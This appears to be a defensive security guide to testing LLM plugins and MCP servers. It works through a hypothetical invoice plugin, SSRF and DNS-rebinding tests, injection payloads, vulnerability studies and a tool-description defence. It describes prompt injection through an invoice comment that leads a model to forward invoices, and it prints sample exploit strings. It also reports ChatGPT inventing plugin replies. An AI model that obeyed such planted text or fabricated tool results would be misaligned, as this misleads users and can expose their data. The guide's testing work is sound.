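# Security Testing of Third-Party Plugins and Integrations for LLM-Based Applications

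## How a plugin works and where its security can fail

A plugin for a large language model (LLM) application is a third-party package that lets the application call an outside service. With plugins, a ChatGPT or Claude user can have the model search a mailbox, open an issue in a code repository or book a restaurant table. The platform operator is the company that runs the model and the application, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. The plugin developer, usually a different company, writes the plugin and runs the server that carries out these actions. Platforms also call plugins apps, connectors, actions or integrations, sometimes with small differences in meaning.

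Security testers look for ways to make an LLM application and its plugins leak data or take actions the user never asked for. Much of this work resembles testing any web service, because a plugin's server is one. The main difference is that a language model determines when to call the server and what to send, based on text that strangers may have partly written.

In a hypothetical example, a small software company offers an invoice plugin to businesses that keep their accounts with an online accounting service. The plugin gives the model three tools, each a function the model can call. `search_invoices` takes a customer's name or a date range and returns the matching invoices. `fetch_attachment` takes a web address, downloads the document there and returns its text. `send_invoice` emails an invoice to an address. The accounting service is the plugin's upstream service, the system whose data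 the plugin reads or changes.

### From ChatGPT plugins to plugin packages

OpenAI added the first plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023 and later turned them into Actions, a component of custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share). Its next generation of integrations used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the standard was revised again in July 2026. According to the vendor Alpic, OpenAI opened a directory of MCP-based apps for ChatGPT in December 2025. OpenAI returned to the word "plugin" in March 2026, when it launched plugins for its coding agent Codex with more than a dozen ready-made integrations (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By early July it had merged its app and plugin catalogues. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, and its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu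 workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for affected Enterprise workspaces. Anthropic's Claude also uses MCP servers, called connectors, to reach outside services. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has plugins similar enough to OpenAI's that OpenAI publishes instructions for converting them.

Users today install a plugin as a folder of files. OpenAI's *Package your plugin* requires only one file, `plugin.json`, which holds the plugin's name, version and description. The folder can also contain skills, which are written instructions for a recurring task, sometimes with scripts attached. Another optional file, `mcp.json`, gives the address and login method of each MCP server, the program that lists the plugin's tools and carries out calls to them. The folder can also include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as before or after a tool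 call. The format has no field for a client secret (the password an application uses to identify itself to a login service), so developers supply it separately.

The layout follows Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared standard that lets developers package a plugin once for several companies' agents. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), the standard was published on 6 August 2026, with Amazon Web Services, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel as partners. The standard covers packaging, but the Agentic AI Foundation leaves decisions about what to trust and run to publishers, provenance systems and each client application's policy.

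These parts run in different places, which matters to a tester. A skill becomes text in the model's context. An MCP server usually runs on the developer's own infrastructure. A hook runs on whichever computer hosts the agent, possibly the user's laptop, so it deserves the most suspicion. OpenAI keeps plugins with hooks out of its public directory of reviewed plugins, and Codex skips a hook until the user has reviewed and trusted it. OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about which clients run hooks. *Plugin architecture* lists both ChatGPT's Work mode and Codex, while the instructions for converting Claude Code plugins state that ChatGPT does not run hooks yet, so a developer who ships hooks should test them in each client.

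### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a bakery owner has installed the invoice plugin and asks ChatGPT to find the unpaid invoice for the Harbour Café and resend it.

The owner controls that request, and the platform operator can see it, but the developer cannot. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that an app receives only the information in the specific call that ChatGPT generates for the task, although ChatGPT may use its memory of the user when it composes that call. The guidelines in OpenAI's *Plugins* also forbid a server to reconstruct the chat log. These limits protect users but make problems harder for a developer to investigate. If an invoice goes to the wrong address, for example, the developer has a record of the call but not of the conversation that produced it.

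Before the model can act on the request, the platform gets a list of tools from the developer's server. Each entry has a name, a description, and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The developer writes all of this text. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also read general instructions that the server supplies on connection, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. The model relies on these texts to choose a tool, and OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that it can do so without the user naming the plugin. The wording of a tool description therefore affects behaviour much as code does.

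Tools also carry annotations, which are labels that mark them as read-only, destructive or able to reach the open internet. In the invoice plugin, `search_invoices` is read-only, `fetch_attachment` reaches the open internet, and `send_invoice` is a write action. The developer sets these labels, and a wrong one can cause the platform to choose the wrong safeguards for a call. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, the labels affect only how ChatGPT or Codex presents a call to the user, and the server must still enforce its own authorisation.

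The model, not the user or the developer, then writes the arguments, here the customer's name. The schema often restricts only their format, so a field for an email address accepts an attacker's address as well as the café's. Administrators of a company workspace can restrict the allowed values further. OpenAI's whitepaper gives the example of an email tool whose recipient field accepts only addresses in an approved domain.

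A user may see the call before it is sent, but the developer cannot count on it. The June 2026 whitepaper describes user confirmation as a requirement for external write actions. According to the changelog, ChatGPT began that same month to let users choose whether connected apps ask always, before making changes, or only before important changes. The platform decides whether re-sending an invoice counts as important. A server that assumes a person has read and approved every `send_invoice` call is relying on a check that may not have happened.

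Next the platform sends its request. Shortened, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_invoices",
    "arguments": { "customer": "Harbour Café" },
    "_meta": {
      "openai/subject": "anon-user-71c",
      "openai/session": "anon-chat-09f",
      "openai/userLocation": { "city": "Bristol", "country": "GB" }
    }
  }
}
```

The model wrote the tool name and the arguments. ChatGPT added the `_meta` block, which contains an anonymised user identifier, an anonymised conversation identifier and a rough location. The developer sees all of this, but the user normally doesn't see the `_meta` block. OpenAI warns developers never to base authorisation on the location or browser details, and to make sure their code works without them. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai*, reports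 calls that arrived with no `_meta` block.

The plugin identifies the user separately through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act in another without sharing a password. The bakery's owner logs in once on the plugin's own login page and approves a set of permissions, called scopes. ChatGPT receives a token, a string that represents that approval, and attaches it to later calls. The platform keeps tokens out of the model's input, which OpenAI says reduces the chance that an attacker could get the model to reveal one.

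An attacker does not have to go through ChatGPT, however. OpenAI's *MCP server* tells developers to put production servers at a stable HTTPS address, and anyone who finds that address can call the server with any arguments. ChatGPT can present a certificate that identifies it as the caller, but the server has to check the certificate, which does not identify the user.

The developer controls the server, which validates the request, carries it out and returns a result. The platform operator can see the request and the reply, but not what happens between them or what the developer stores afterwards. `search_invoices` is fairly ordinary code, but `fetch_attachment` is more dangerous because it opens any address it receives. This can allow server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. The server can often reach machines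 on its internal network that the attacker cannot, and on many cloud services one internal address returns temporary credentials. Plugins without such a tool may have the same problem, since ChatGPT passes files to a tool as download addresses for the server to open.

To find the invoice, the developer's server calls the accounting service. The company that runs that service controls what happens there and can log the query, though it receives the plugin's credentials and not the owner's words. The platform receives none of this exchange. The typical failure is the confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. If the invoice server holds one master key to the accounting service and accepts an account number in the arguments without checking it, any customer can read another company's invoices by supplying that company's number. The accounting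 service cannot detect this because the key is valid.

The reply travels back through the developer's server to the platform. In ChatGPT, the model reads the reply's structured data and text content. A separate metadata part goes only to the plugin's visual component, if it has one. The metadata is hidden from the model but still reaches the user's ChatGPT client, so it is a poor place for secrets. OpenAI offers workspace administrators logs with the content of each app request and response, which it keeps for 30 days.

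The developer controls the format of the reply but not all of its text. For example, the café may have left a comment on the invoice through the accounting service's payment page, and `search_invoices` returns that comment with everything else. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model wrongly follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. If the comment asks the reader to forward the year's invoices to a new address, a model with access to `send_invoice` might do it, whereas ordinary accounting software would only display the comment.

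In the last step, the model reads the reply and either answers the user or makes another call, to the same plugin or a different one. The platform controls this step, and the developer can observe it only if the next call comes to the developer's own server. ChatGPT has sent a conversation identifier since January 2026, which helps the developer connect that call with the earlier one. For the bakery, the next call should be `send_invoice`. But if the café's comment contains a link to a "delivery note", the model may first call `fetch_attachment` with that link. The outsider's link has then passed through the accounting service, the developer's server and the model, and back to the server as the argument of a tool that opens links. A tester who examined each part separately could easily miss this route.

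### What earlier threat models found

Threat modelling is the systematic search for ways to attack a system. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner provide an early example for LLM plugins in *LLM Platform Security* (2023), which studies the original ChatGPT plugins. They listed what users, plugins and the platform could each do, asked how each might use those abilities against the others, and grouped the possible attacks by the attacker's goal. Their taxonomy covers attacks between plugins and users, between plugins and the platform, and between one plugin and another. They then compared it with the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, reading each plugin's manifest (the file that describes it) and interface specification. They installed and tested plugins where they suspected a problem.

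The researchers counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could hijack a user's account on another service, and 12 that could capture requests meant for another plugin. ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for managing remote servers, asked users for their passwords or private keys. The description of AMZPRO, which helped people write product listings for Amazon, included an instruction to reply in English. ChatGPT then replied in English for the rest of the session, even to a user who wrote in another language and never used the plugin. Expedia's plugin included an instruction to always use it for travel questions. When the researchers installed two rival travel plugins beside it, ChatGPT sent their questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

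These figures are counts of plugins capable of risky behaviour, not of attacks, and Iqbal and colleagues accept that bugs or careless practice could explain many of these cases. OpenAI responded to their report by saying that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, but the researchers disagreed.

For a plugin developer, the most useful entries may be the ones where the plugin is the victim. A user can crash the server by sending very large input. Another plugin working on the same multi-part request can alter the data that the model passes on. The model can also make up a plugin's reply. When the researchers asked two shopping plugins for shoes, ChatGPT showed the same products under both names, although one shop sold beauty products and very likely no shoes.

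Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, similarly examined custom GPTs in three cases: only the GPT is malicious, only the user is malicious, or both are. An attack could come through conversation, files, the network, commands that the GPT runs, or authentication. They searched these five channels for threats using STRIDE, a standard checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

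The researchers named 26 attack routes and validated 19 of them in part or in full. In one of these, a custom GPT told to fetch code from GitHub visited an address on that site chosen by the attacker, while the user saw only the message "Talking to github.com". The study's table lists 15 techniques, so the total of 26 seems to count a technique once for each kind of attacker who could use it. Partial validation includes cases where a full test was difficult or might have affected the live system. The researchers left other routes untested because they feared such effects.

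Both studies describe systems that OpenAI has replaced or is retiring, so their counts don't describe today's directory. Their categories remain more useful, although some of the attacks now occur in different parts of the system. In 2023 OpenAI required plugin developers to build their own confirmation steps for requests that might change user data, whereas ChatGPT now handles confirmation itself. Custom GPTs could run Python on OpenAI's systems, while a current package can put the developer's own scripts and hooks on the user's machine. Plugins can also display interactive components in the conversation, and OpenAI runs these components in a sandbox with restricted network access. OpenAI's current guidelines forbid descriptions that steer the model towards one plugin over others, which would rule out an instruction like Expedia's.

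In 2023, plugins could change without the platform reviewing the update, and this weakness largely remains. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms host plugins' source code so that they could review every update. Skills and settings can now be inspected in the plugin's package, but the developer still hosts the MCP server, whose behaviour can change without any change to the package.

### From threats to tests

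A threat on a list becomes a test once someone has specified who could carry it out, what input to try, and which observable result would confirm it. It is important to fix that result beforehand. Otherwise a strange reply from the model can look like a security flaw, and a real flaw can pass as a strange reply. For the invoice plugin, a first list might look like this:

| Threat | Who could try it | Test | Result that confirms the flaw |
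| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `fetch_attachment` opens internal addresses (SSRF) | Anyone who can get an address into a call | Pass it the address of a harmless test server inside the developer's network | The test server logs a request |
| `search_invoices` returns another company's data (confused deputy) | Any customer of the plugin | Log in as test company A and ask for an invoice of test company B | Any of B's data in the reply |
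| `send_invoice` works without a valid login | Anyone who knows the server's address | Send calls with no token, and with an expired one | An email goes out |
| A comment on an invoice triggers `send_invoice` (prompt injection) | Anyone who can comment on an invoice | Plant an instruction in a comment, then ask the model to summarise the invoice | A `send_invoice` call that the user did not request |
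| Another plugin changes the recipient of an invoice | The developer of that plugin | Install a second test plugin that returns a false email address for the café | `send_invoice` arrives with the false address |

A clean result is more reliable for some tests in the table than for others. If the code doesn't change, a server that rejects an expired token today will very probably reject it tomorrow. A model that ignores a planted comment may follow it on the next attempt, or after the operator updates the model, so testers need to repeat that test many times and report how often the model follows the comment. The false-address test also depends on how the platform combines plugins, which the invoice plugin's developer cannot change. The developer can still limit the damage by letting `send_invoice` send only to addresses already on file with the accounting service.

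The SSRF test can start with a direct call to the server or with a conversation in ChatGPT. If the model declines to pass on an internal address, the tester learns only how the model behaved that time. The server might still open the same address for anyone who calls it directly, so it makes sense to test the server's code without the model first.

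## Testing the code that carries out each tool call

In the bakery example, a link that an outsider put in an invoice comment could become the argument of `fetch_attachment`. The server has no way to distinguish that call from one the bakery's owner wanted, so its code must treat every argument as if a stranger wrote it, even when the owner is honest.

The arguments in a tool call sometimes come from a stranger, because an MCP server accepts requests from any client, as PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from a maker of web testing tools, notes. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells developers to validate all inputs on the server, even if the model provided them. The July 2026 MCP specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires this of every server. Neither OpenAI's page nor the specification explains what a safe web address or file name looks like, so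 the developer has to work that out for each argument.

The input schema does some of this work. It can reject a call that lacks a customer name, or one with text where a number belongs. But most dangerous values have the right type. The MCP specification uses a tool called `execute_sql` as an example, and its schema describes the main argument like this:

```json
"query": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "The SQL query to execute"
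}
```

This schema accepts both a query that lists one customer's orders and a query that deletes the table. A schema that requires `fetch_attachment` to receive a well-formed web address still accepts `http://127.0.0.1/admin`, which points to the server itself. Schemas help most when an argument has few legitimate values. If `search_invoices` accepts a status of only "paid" or "unpaid", an attacker can do little with that argument, provided that the server enforces the list itself. A tester can check this by sending a third value directly to the server.

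Code has what researchers call a taint-style vulnerability when an untrusted value can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or opening a file, without an adequate check. To test for one, the tester puts a harmless, recognisable value into the tool call's argument and looks for its effect on that operation. These tests belong on a staging server, which is a private copy of the real server with invented data. The tester calls it directly, without the model.

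Under the MCP specification, servers should report a failed input check inside an ordinary result, with the field `isError` set to true, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. A test script that checks only whether the request succeeded would therefore count the rejected call as successful.

### Commands, files and database queries

Command injection can occur when a tool wraps an existing command-line program. Suppose `fetch_attachment` saves each download under the file name in its address and then converts it to text with a separate program. To run the converter, the tool puts the file name into a command and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command. If the file is called `note.pdf; touch marker-41`, the shell runs the converter and then creates an empty file called `marker-41`. The tester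 serves a document under that name from a test host and checks whether `marker-41` appears on the staging server.

The developer can fix this by running the converter directly and passing the file name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it. Saving the download under a name that the server generates is even better.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a flaw in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official MCP server for the version-control program Git. The server's `git_diff` and `git_checkout` tools passed their arguments to Git without sanitizing them, which Anthropic fixed in version 2025.12.17. The paper's example of an attack begins with `--output=` and continues with a semicolon and a command that sends the machine's password file to the attacker. These two parts need separate tests because the command after the semicolon runs only if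 a shell reads it, while `--output`, a Git option that writes results to a file, could do damage without a shell. Testers should therefore also try values that begin with a hyphen, and the server should reject them wherever no legitimate value begins with one.

The same release fixed a path traversal flaw, in which an argument directs the server to files outside its permitted folder. An administrator could restrict mcp-server-git to one repository, but the server did not properly check the `repo_path` argument against that restriction. The value `../another-repo/.git` could therefore give access to another repository, because `..` means the parent folder.

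To test safely whether a tool can read files outside its permitted folder, the tester places a marker file containing an invented phrase just outside that folder. The tester then requests the file using `../`, its full path, a path with the dots and slashes encoded, and a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). If any reply contains the phrase, the tool has the flaw. If the permitted folder is `/data/acme`, the marker's folder should have a name like `/data/acme-old`, because some checks only compare the beginning of the path.

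To repair this, the server should resolve all dots and links in the path to find its real location, then check that this location is inside the permitted folder, and only then open exactly that location. The check and the operation must use the same form of the path, as He and colleagues explain. The invoice plugin could avoid most of the problem by accepting an invoice number and finding the file itself.

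Unsafe database queries follow a similar pattern. Suppose the developer keeps a copy of customers' invoices in a database to speed up `search_invoices`. The difference between the unsafe and the safe version is small, as a guide by the website AgentReady, *MCP security best practices*, illustrates with a similar search. For the invoice plugin it would be:

```js
// Unsafe: the name becomes part of the query
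db.query(`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '${name}'`)

// Safe: the name travels separately from the query
db.query('SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = $1', [name])
```

A good first test is to search for a customer called O'Brien. In the unsafe version, the apostrophe ends the name early and the database returns an error. This is only a candidate finding, since the error could have another cause. The tester then searches for `x' OR '1'='1`, which the unsafe version turns into a condition that is true for every row. A reply containing all the invoices in the staging database confirms the flaw. The safe version treats the whole string as a name and finds no matching customer.

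Databases generally don't accept a column name or a sort order as a value separate from the query, so the server should choose these from a fixed list. A tool like `execute_sql` is harder to protect because the whole query is the argument. The developer has to restrict the tool's database account, for example to reading a few tables, and test the restriction by trying to write data and to read a table the account shouldn't have access to.

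### Testing `fetch_attachment` for SSRF

In server-side request forgery, the untrusted value is an address and the dangerous operation is an outgoing web request. According to OpenAI's guidance, server code has no network restrictions beyond those of the developer's own hosting. In September 2026, the PHP framework Laravel fixed a flaw that closely parallels `fetch_attachment`. Its AI toolkit let the client supply files as web addresses, and the server downloaded them without checking the addresses first (Barnes, 2026, *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*). The flaw had no CVE number (the usual public identifier for a known flaw) when Laravel announced it, so scanners that rely on those numbers could miss it.

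The invoice plugin's developer decides to allow attachments only from a short list of hosts. Testing this rule requires a few harmless targets. In the table below, `example.com` stands for the developer's own domain, and 10.0.0.9 is a marker server inside the staging network that returns an invented phrase and logs every connection. A report in DevGuard, a vulnerability database, describes the same method being used on another server, mcp-searxng. The tester ran a harmless service on their own machine that returned a fake secret. Such a target can show that a plugin reaches a forbidden host without anyone requesting real cloud credentials.

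Before starting, the tester should connect to the marker server from the staging machine with an ordinary command. Otherwise an empty log might only mean that the server was off.

| Test | Address and set-up | Expected result | Result that reveals a problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed host | `https://files.example.com/note.pdf`, on the list | The tool returns the text of the note | A refusal, which also makes the refusals below meaningless |
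| Disallowed host | `https://other.example.com/note.pdf`, public but not on the list | A refusal, and no request in that host's log | Any request in the log |
| Redirect to a private address | `https://files.example.com/jump`, which redirects to `http://10.0.0.9/` | One request to the allowed host, then a refusal | A connection in the marker server's log |
| Private address on the first lookup | `https://twice.example.com/note.pdf`, on the list, with 10.0.0.9 as its address | A refusal | A connection in the marker server's log |
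| Private address on the second lookup | The same name, with a public test server's address on the first lookup and 10.0.0.9 on the second | A download from the public address, or a refusal | A connection in the marker server's log |

The last two tests use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a host's name into a numerical address. Whoever controls a domain controls the answers and can change them from one moment to the next. This defeats a check that looks reasonable:

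```python
address = look_up(host)      # first lookup: a public address
if is_private(address):
    refuse()
download(url)                # second lookup: 10.0.0.9
```

The check validates the address correctly, but `download` receives the name instead, so it looks the name up again and connects to whatever address comes back. Security researchers call this DNS rebinding.

The developers of mcp-atlassian, an MCP server for the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, made this mistake while fixing an earlier SSRF flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, their fix looked up the host once, approved the result and then discarded it. The finder replaced the lookup function with a fake that returned a public address on the first lookup and the cloud credentials address, 169.254.169.254, on the second. The check passed, and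 the second lookup returned the forbidden address. As a control, the finder made the first lookup return the forbidden address, and the check blocked it.

The report states that its test used a fake DNS lookup rather than an attack on a running server. A real attacker would also need a DNS server that changes its answer in the short interval between the check and the connection. For a developer, though, a fake lookup is arguably the better test because it gives the same result every time, while a live test depends on timing and cached DNS answers. To fix the flaw, the code should connect to the address that passed the check and use the host name only for the certificate check and the request itself. Version 0.22.0 of mcp-atlassian fixed the flaw. The host name came from a request header rather than a tool argument, so testers should look for addresses in headers too.

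Redirects create the same problem without any DNS tricks. The address in the argument passes the check, but the allowed host replies with a different address and the web client follows it. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, advises servers not to follow redirects by default and, if they do, to check each new destination as strictly as the first.

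A tool that accepts any public host, rather than a short list, depends even more on its check for private addresses. These checks fail in several ways:

- One check in mcp-searxng examined only the text of the host name and never looked it up, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026). Anyone could pass it with a public name that pointed to a private address.
- The report on DevGuard found that mcp-searxng's hardened mode still let through `0.0.0.0` and private addresses written in a newer format, IPv6.
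- ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, had a hand-written check that missed another IPv6 form of the cloud credentials address, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54450* (2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises against writing such checks by hand, because attackers know more ways to write an address than most developers do. The guide addresses the client side, where SSRF can affect the platform's own servers, but the advice applies equally to tools. Even dedicated validation code can be wrong. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2 December 2026) reports an SSRF flaw in the two functions mcp-fetch-server uses to validate addresses. The flaw has a severity of 9.2 out of 10, and version 1.2.0 fixes it.

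The developer should repeat the tests for every component that downloads something. According to an October 2026 advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database, the agent framework PraisonAI could fetch pages with either a simple web client or an automated browser. The browser looked up domain names and followed redirects itself, without a check on each connection.

As a second layer of protection outside the code, the developer can have the hosting environment block outgoing connections to private addresses, or send all requests through a proxy that does so. But this layer can hide a broken check during testing, because the marker server's log stays empty whether or not the check works. It makes sense to run the tests in the table once with the block lifted on the staging server, to test the code, and once with it in place.

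The marker log also gives the developer better evidence than an outsider can get, because it records the connection itself. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, counted SSRF as confirmed if the reply contained text typical of cloud credentials services, or if a request to an unreachable address took over five seconds longer than a normal one. Such a delay only suggests that the server tried to connect.

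### One flaw in five organisations

In October 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that five organisations had fixed SSRF in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. One independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported all five flaws and also wrote the draft that recommends checking redirects.

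Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had the same type of flaw, although it did clean its inputs. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), its web client did not restrict redirects or check the addresses it connected to. An attacker could trigger a redirect on the intended host with a crafted path, without supplying a full web address. Such a server might therefore pass the disallowed-host test in the table above but fail the redirect test. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity of 8.0. Google's fix added protection against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

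JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an approved list, while the other fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Testing only the tool that checked domains would have missed this flaw, as would reviewing the original project.

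Weaviate limited its Google module to Google's own hosts. DINUM's server, which gives access to France's open-data platform, fetched addresses that came from others.

Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. He regards the five repairs as confirmation. One of his posts from that month, *The security problem nobody is talking about* (2026), mentions the mechanism: a model with a web address and a fetch tool can probe internal services.

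These cases support the claim that competent teams make this mistake independently, but they don't show how common it is, because the account doesn't give the number of servers he examined without finding the flaw. Google's vulnerability record supports the Google case, but Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account for much of the detail about the other four. He also says that five US federal MCP servers still have open findings, including one for veterans' claims.

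The July 2026 version of the MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. Mohiuddin's draft therefore overstates the problem with that version when it blames the specification for having no binding security requirements. But the requirement is so general that a developer could honestly believe Google's original code met it.

### What the vulnerability records show

Two studies have counted publicly reported flaws in MCP software. The first, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, July 2026), found 53 flaws in 45 servers. Of these, 35 were the relevant flaws among 116 entries in a February 2026 search of the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP". The other 18 came from the security advisories and issue reports of 100 MCP servers on GitHub, chosen largely by popularity.

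The second study is the November 2026 one by He and colleagues that describes the flaws in mcp-server-git. They started with 119 CVE records from January 2025 to February 2026. Most of these concerned other things called MCP, such as chip components, and further filtering left 24. Only 11 were in MCP servers, with 8 in clients and 5 in software development kits.

| Type of flaw | Shi and colleagues (53 flaws) | He and colleagues (24 flaws) |
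| --- | --- | --- |
| Command injection | 27 | 7 |
| Path traversal | 9 | 5 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | 2 |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | 2 |
| SSRF | 3 | No category |
| Code injection or remote code execution | 2 | 4 |
| SQL injection | 2 | No category |
| Other | 0 | 4 |

In the first study, 43 of the 53 flaws (81%) were taint-style. Forty of the 53 took effect when the model called a tool, and the other 13 when the server registered its tools with the client. In the second, He and colleagues attributed 18 of the 24 flaws (75%) to insufficient input validation. They found that 21 of the 24 were of high or critical severity, but caution that the sample is small and that people may be more likely to disclose serious flaws.

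Both studies found that command injection is the most common type, but they are not independent, since both drew on public vulnerability records up to February 2026. Those records also depend on what people chose to look for and report. SSRF accounts for only 3 of the 53 flaws in the first study, but most of the SSRF cases described above became public after its data collection ended. I would not use the table to decide which tests to skip. Command injection is a small risk for a plugin that never runs a command, while a plugin with a tool like `fetch_attachment` should be tested for SSRF even if SSRF is rare in the records.

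Shi and colleagues also examined how developers repaired the flaws. The average repair changed about 204 lines across 3.3 files and took 37 days from the first public report. Of 41 repairs, 19 replaced the dangerous code with a safer design, 17 cleaned the input, three removed the feature, and two isolated it from the rest of the system. Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable.

The main example is an SSRF flaw in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text. Its developer added a rule that blocked private addresses, but a user soon pointed out that the rule could be bypassed. The published code applies the rule to the host name in the original address, just before the download. The redirect and second-lookup tests in the table are designed for this kind of fix.

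### Whether guidance to the model can replace a check

Because these repairs are slow and incomplete, Shi and colleagues argue that developers should try a different approach. Their system, SpellSmith, rewrites the tool descriptions and leaves the server's code unchanged. The new descriptions identify the risky operation, the arguments that might carry hostile input and the requests the model should refuse. A second component prompts the model to reconsider each call before sending it.

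They tested this with 792 malicious prompts based on the real flaws, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Tool description | Without reconsideration | With reconsideration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about such flaws | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
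| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The best result, 0.13%, is a single case out of 792. But a plugin developer can't achieve it alone, because the platform runs the model and would have to add the reconsideration step. The developer controls the description, and with that defense alone, attacks still succeeded in about one case in eleven. Oddly, a warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as a warning about the right one. Perhaps any specific warning makes the model more suspicious, and might also make it refuse more legitimate requests. The benchmark contains only malicious prompts, so it can't be used to test this.

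I think guidance to the model is no substitute for a check in code. A tool's description affects only the model, so it can't stop an attacker who calls the server directly. SpellSmith's threat model leaves this attacker out because it assumes that attacks arrive through prompts. A developer can show that the description offers no protection here by adding the strongest possible warning to `fetch_attachment` and sending the redirect test straight to the staging server. The warning will not change the result.

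The protection also depends on the model. The study tested only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so a developer cannot assume the same figures for the models that ChatGPT or Claude uses today, or for the next update. A correct check in code works whichever model makes the call.

The paper claims that SpellSmith is about as effective as code repairs and much cheaper, but its results compare only different descriptions, with and without reconsideration. Code repairs can also fail, as 4 of 41 did. These failures are easier to deal with because a tester can find the input that gets through, and the developer can correct the code and repeat the test.

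Guidance is still useful. OpenAI recommends descriptions that discourage misuse alongside server-side validation, and a company that relies on someone else's unfixed server may have few other options. Guidance can also help where the server has no rule to apply, for example when two email addresses are both permitted but the user meant only one.

While a developer repairs a flaw in `fetch_attachment`, switching the tool off is safer than adding a warning. PortSwigger notes that a server may hide a tool and still carry out calls to it, so removing `fetch_attachment` from the tool list is not enough. After the change, the tester should call it by name and confirm that the server rejects the call as an unknown tool.

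## Automated scanners and how to check their findings

A developer can test the invoice plugin's three tools by hand, but a company that has fifty tools or changes its code every week needs software to suggest where to look first. Scanners read a plugin's code and tool descriptions, or send calls to its tools, and list possible flaws. Each one is a candidate finding until someone reproduces its effect.

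### How a scanner works through a plugin

The scanner starts by finding the tools. In a Python version of the invoice plugin, the code for `fetch_attachment` might look like this:

```python
@server.tool(description="Download an attachment from an approved host")
def fetch_attachment(url: str) -> str:
    return to_text(download(url))
```

The first line registers the function below it as a tool. This function is the tool's handler, the code that runs when a call arrives. Other developers register tools in configuration files or exported lists, or write one large function that uses the tool's name to choose which code to run. A scanner has to recognise all these styles to link each tool to its handler.

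The scanner then traces each argument from the handler onwards. Here `url` goes to `download`, which may be in another file, and then into a web request. If the scanner finds no adequate check along the way, it records a candidate SSRF vulnerability. Some scanners also look for chains across tools, such as from an invoice comment through `search_invoices` to `fetch_attachment`. Finally, the scanner may propose a test that specifies one or more calls and the effect to look for.

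Ordinary code scanners such as Semgrep and CodeQL can trace data through a program, but they often don't recognise where that data enters a plugin. The MCP library, not the developer's own code, calls `fetch_attachment` when a tool call arrives. Without a rule for this style of registration, a scanner may not treat `url` as untrusted. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built on CodeQL that needed 1,232 additional lines of queries to cover MCP servers.

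*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) points out a second gap: ordinary scanners have no model of tool descriptions, so they cannot use them to report what a tool can do. In the example, the words "from an approved host" state a rule that the code should enforce. An ordinary scanner treats them like any other text, so it cannot detect that the visible code lacks this check.

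Chains of tool calls are even harder for scanners to detect. `search_invoices` never calls `fetch_attachment`, and the model or the user determines the order of calls, so a call graph shows no connection between the two functions.

### SCAN-MCP, from source code to sandbox

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a system that covers all of these steps. The researchers collected MCP servers from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025. After removing duplicates and servers without tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

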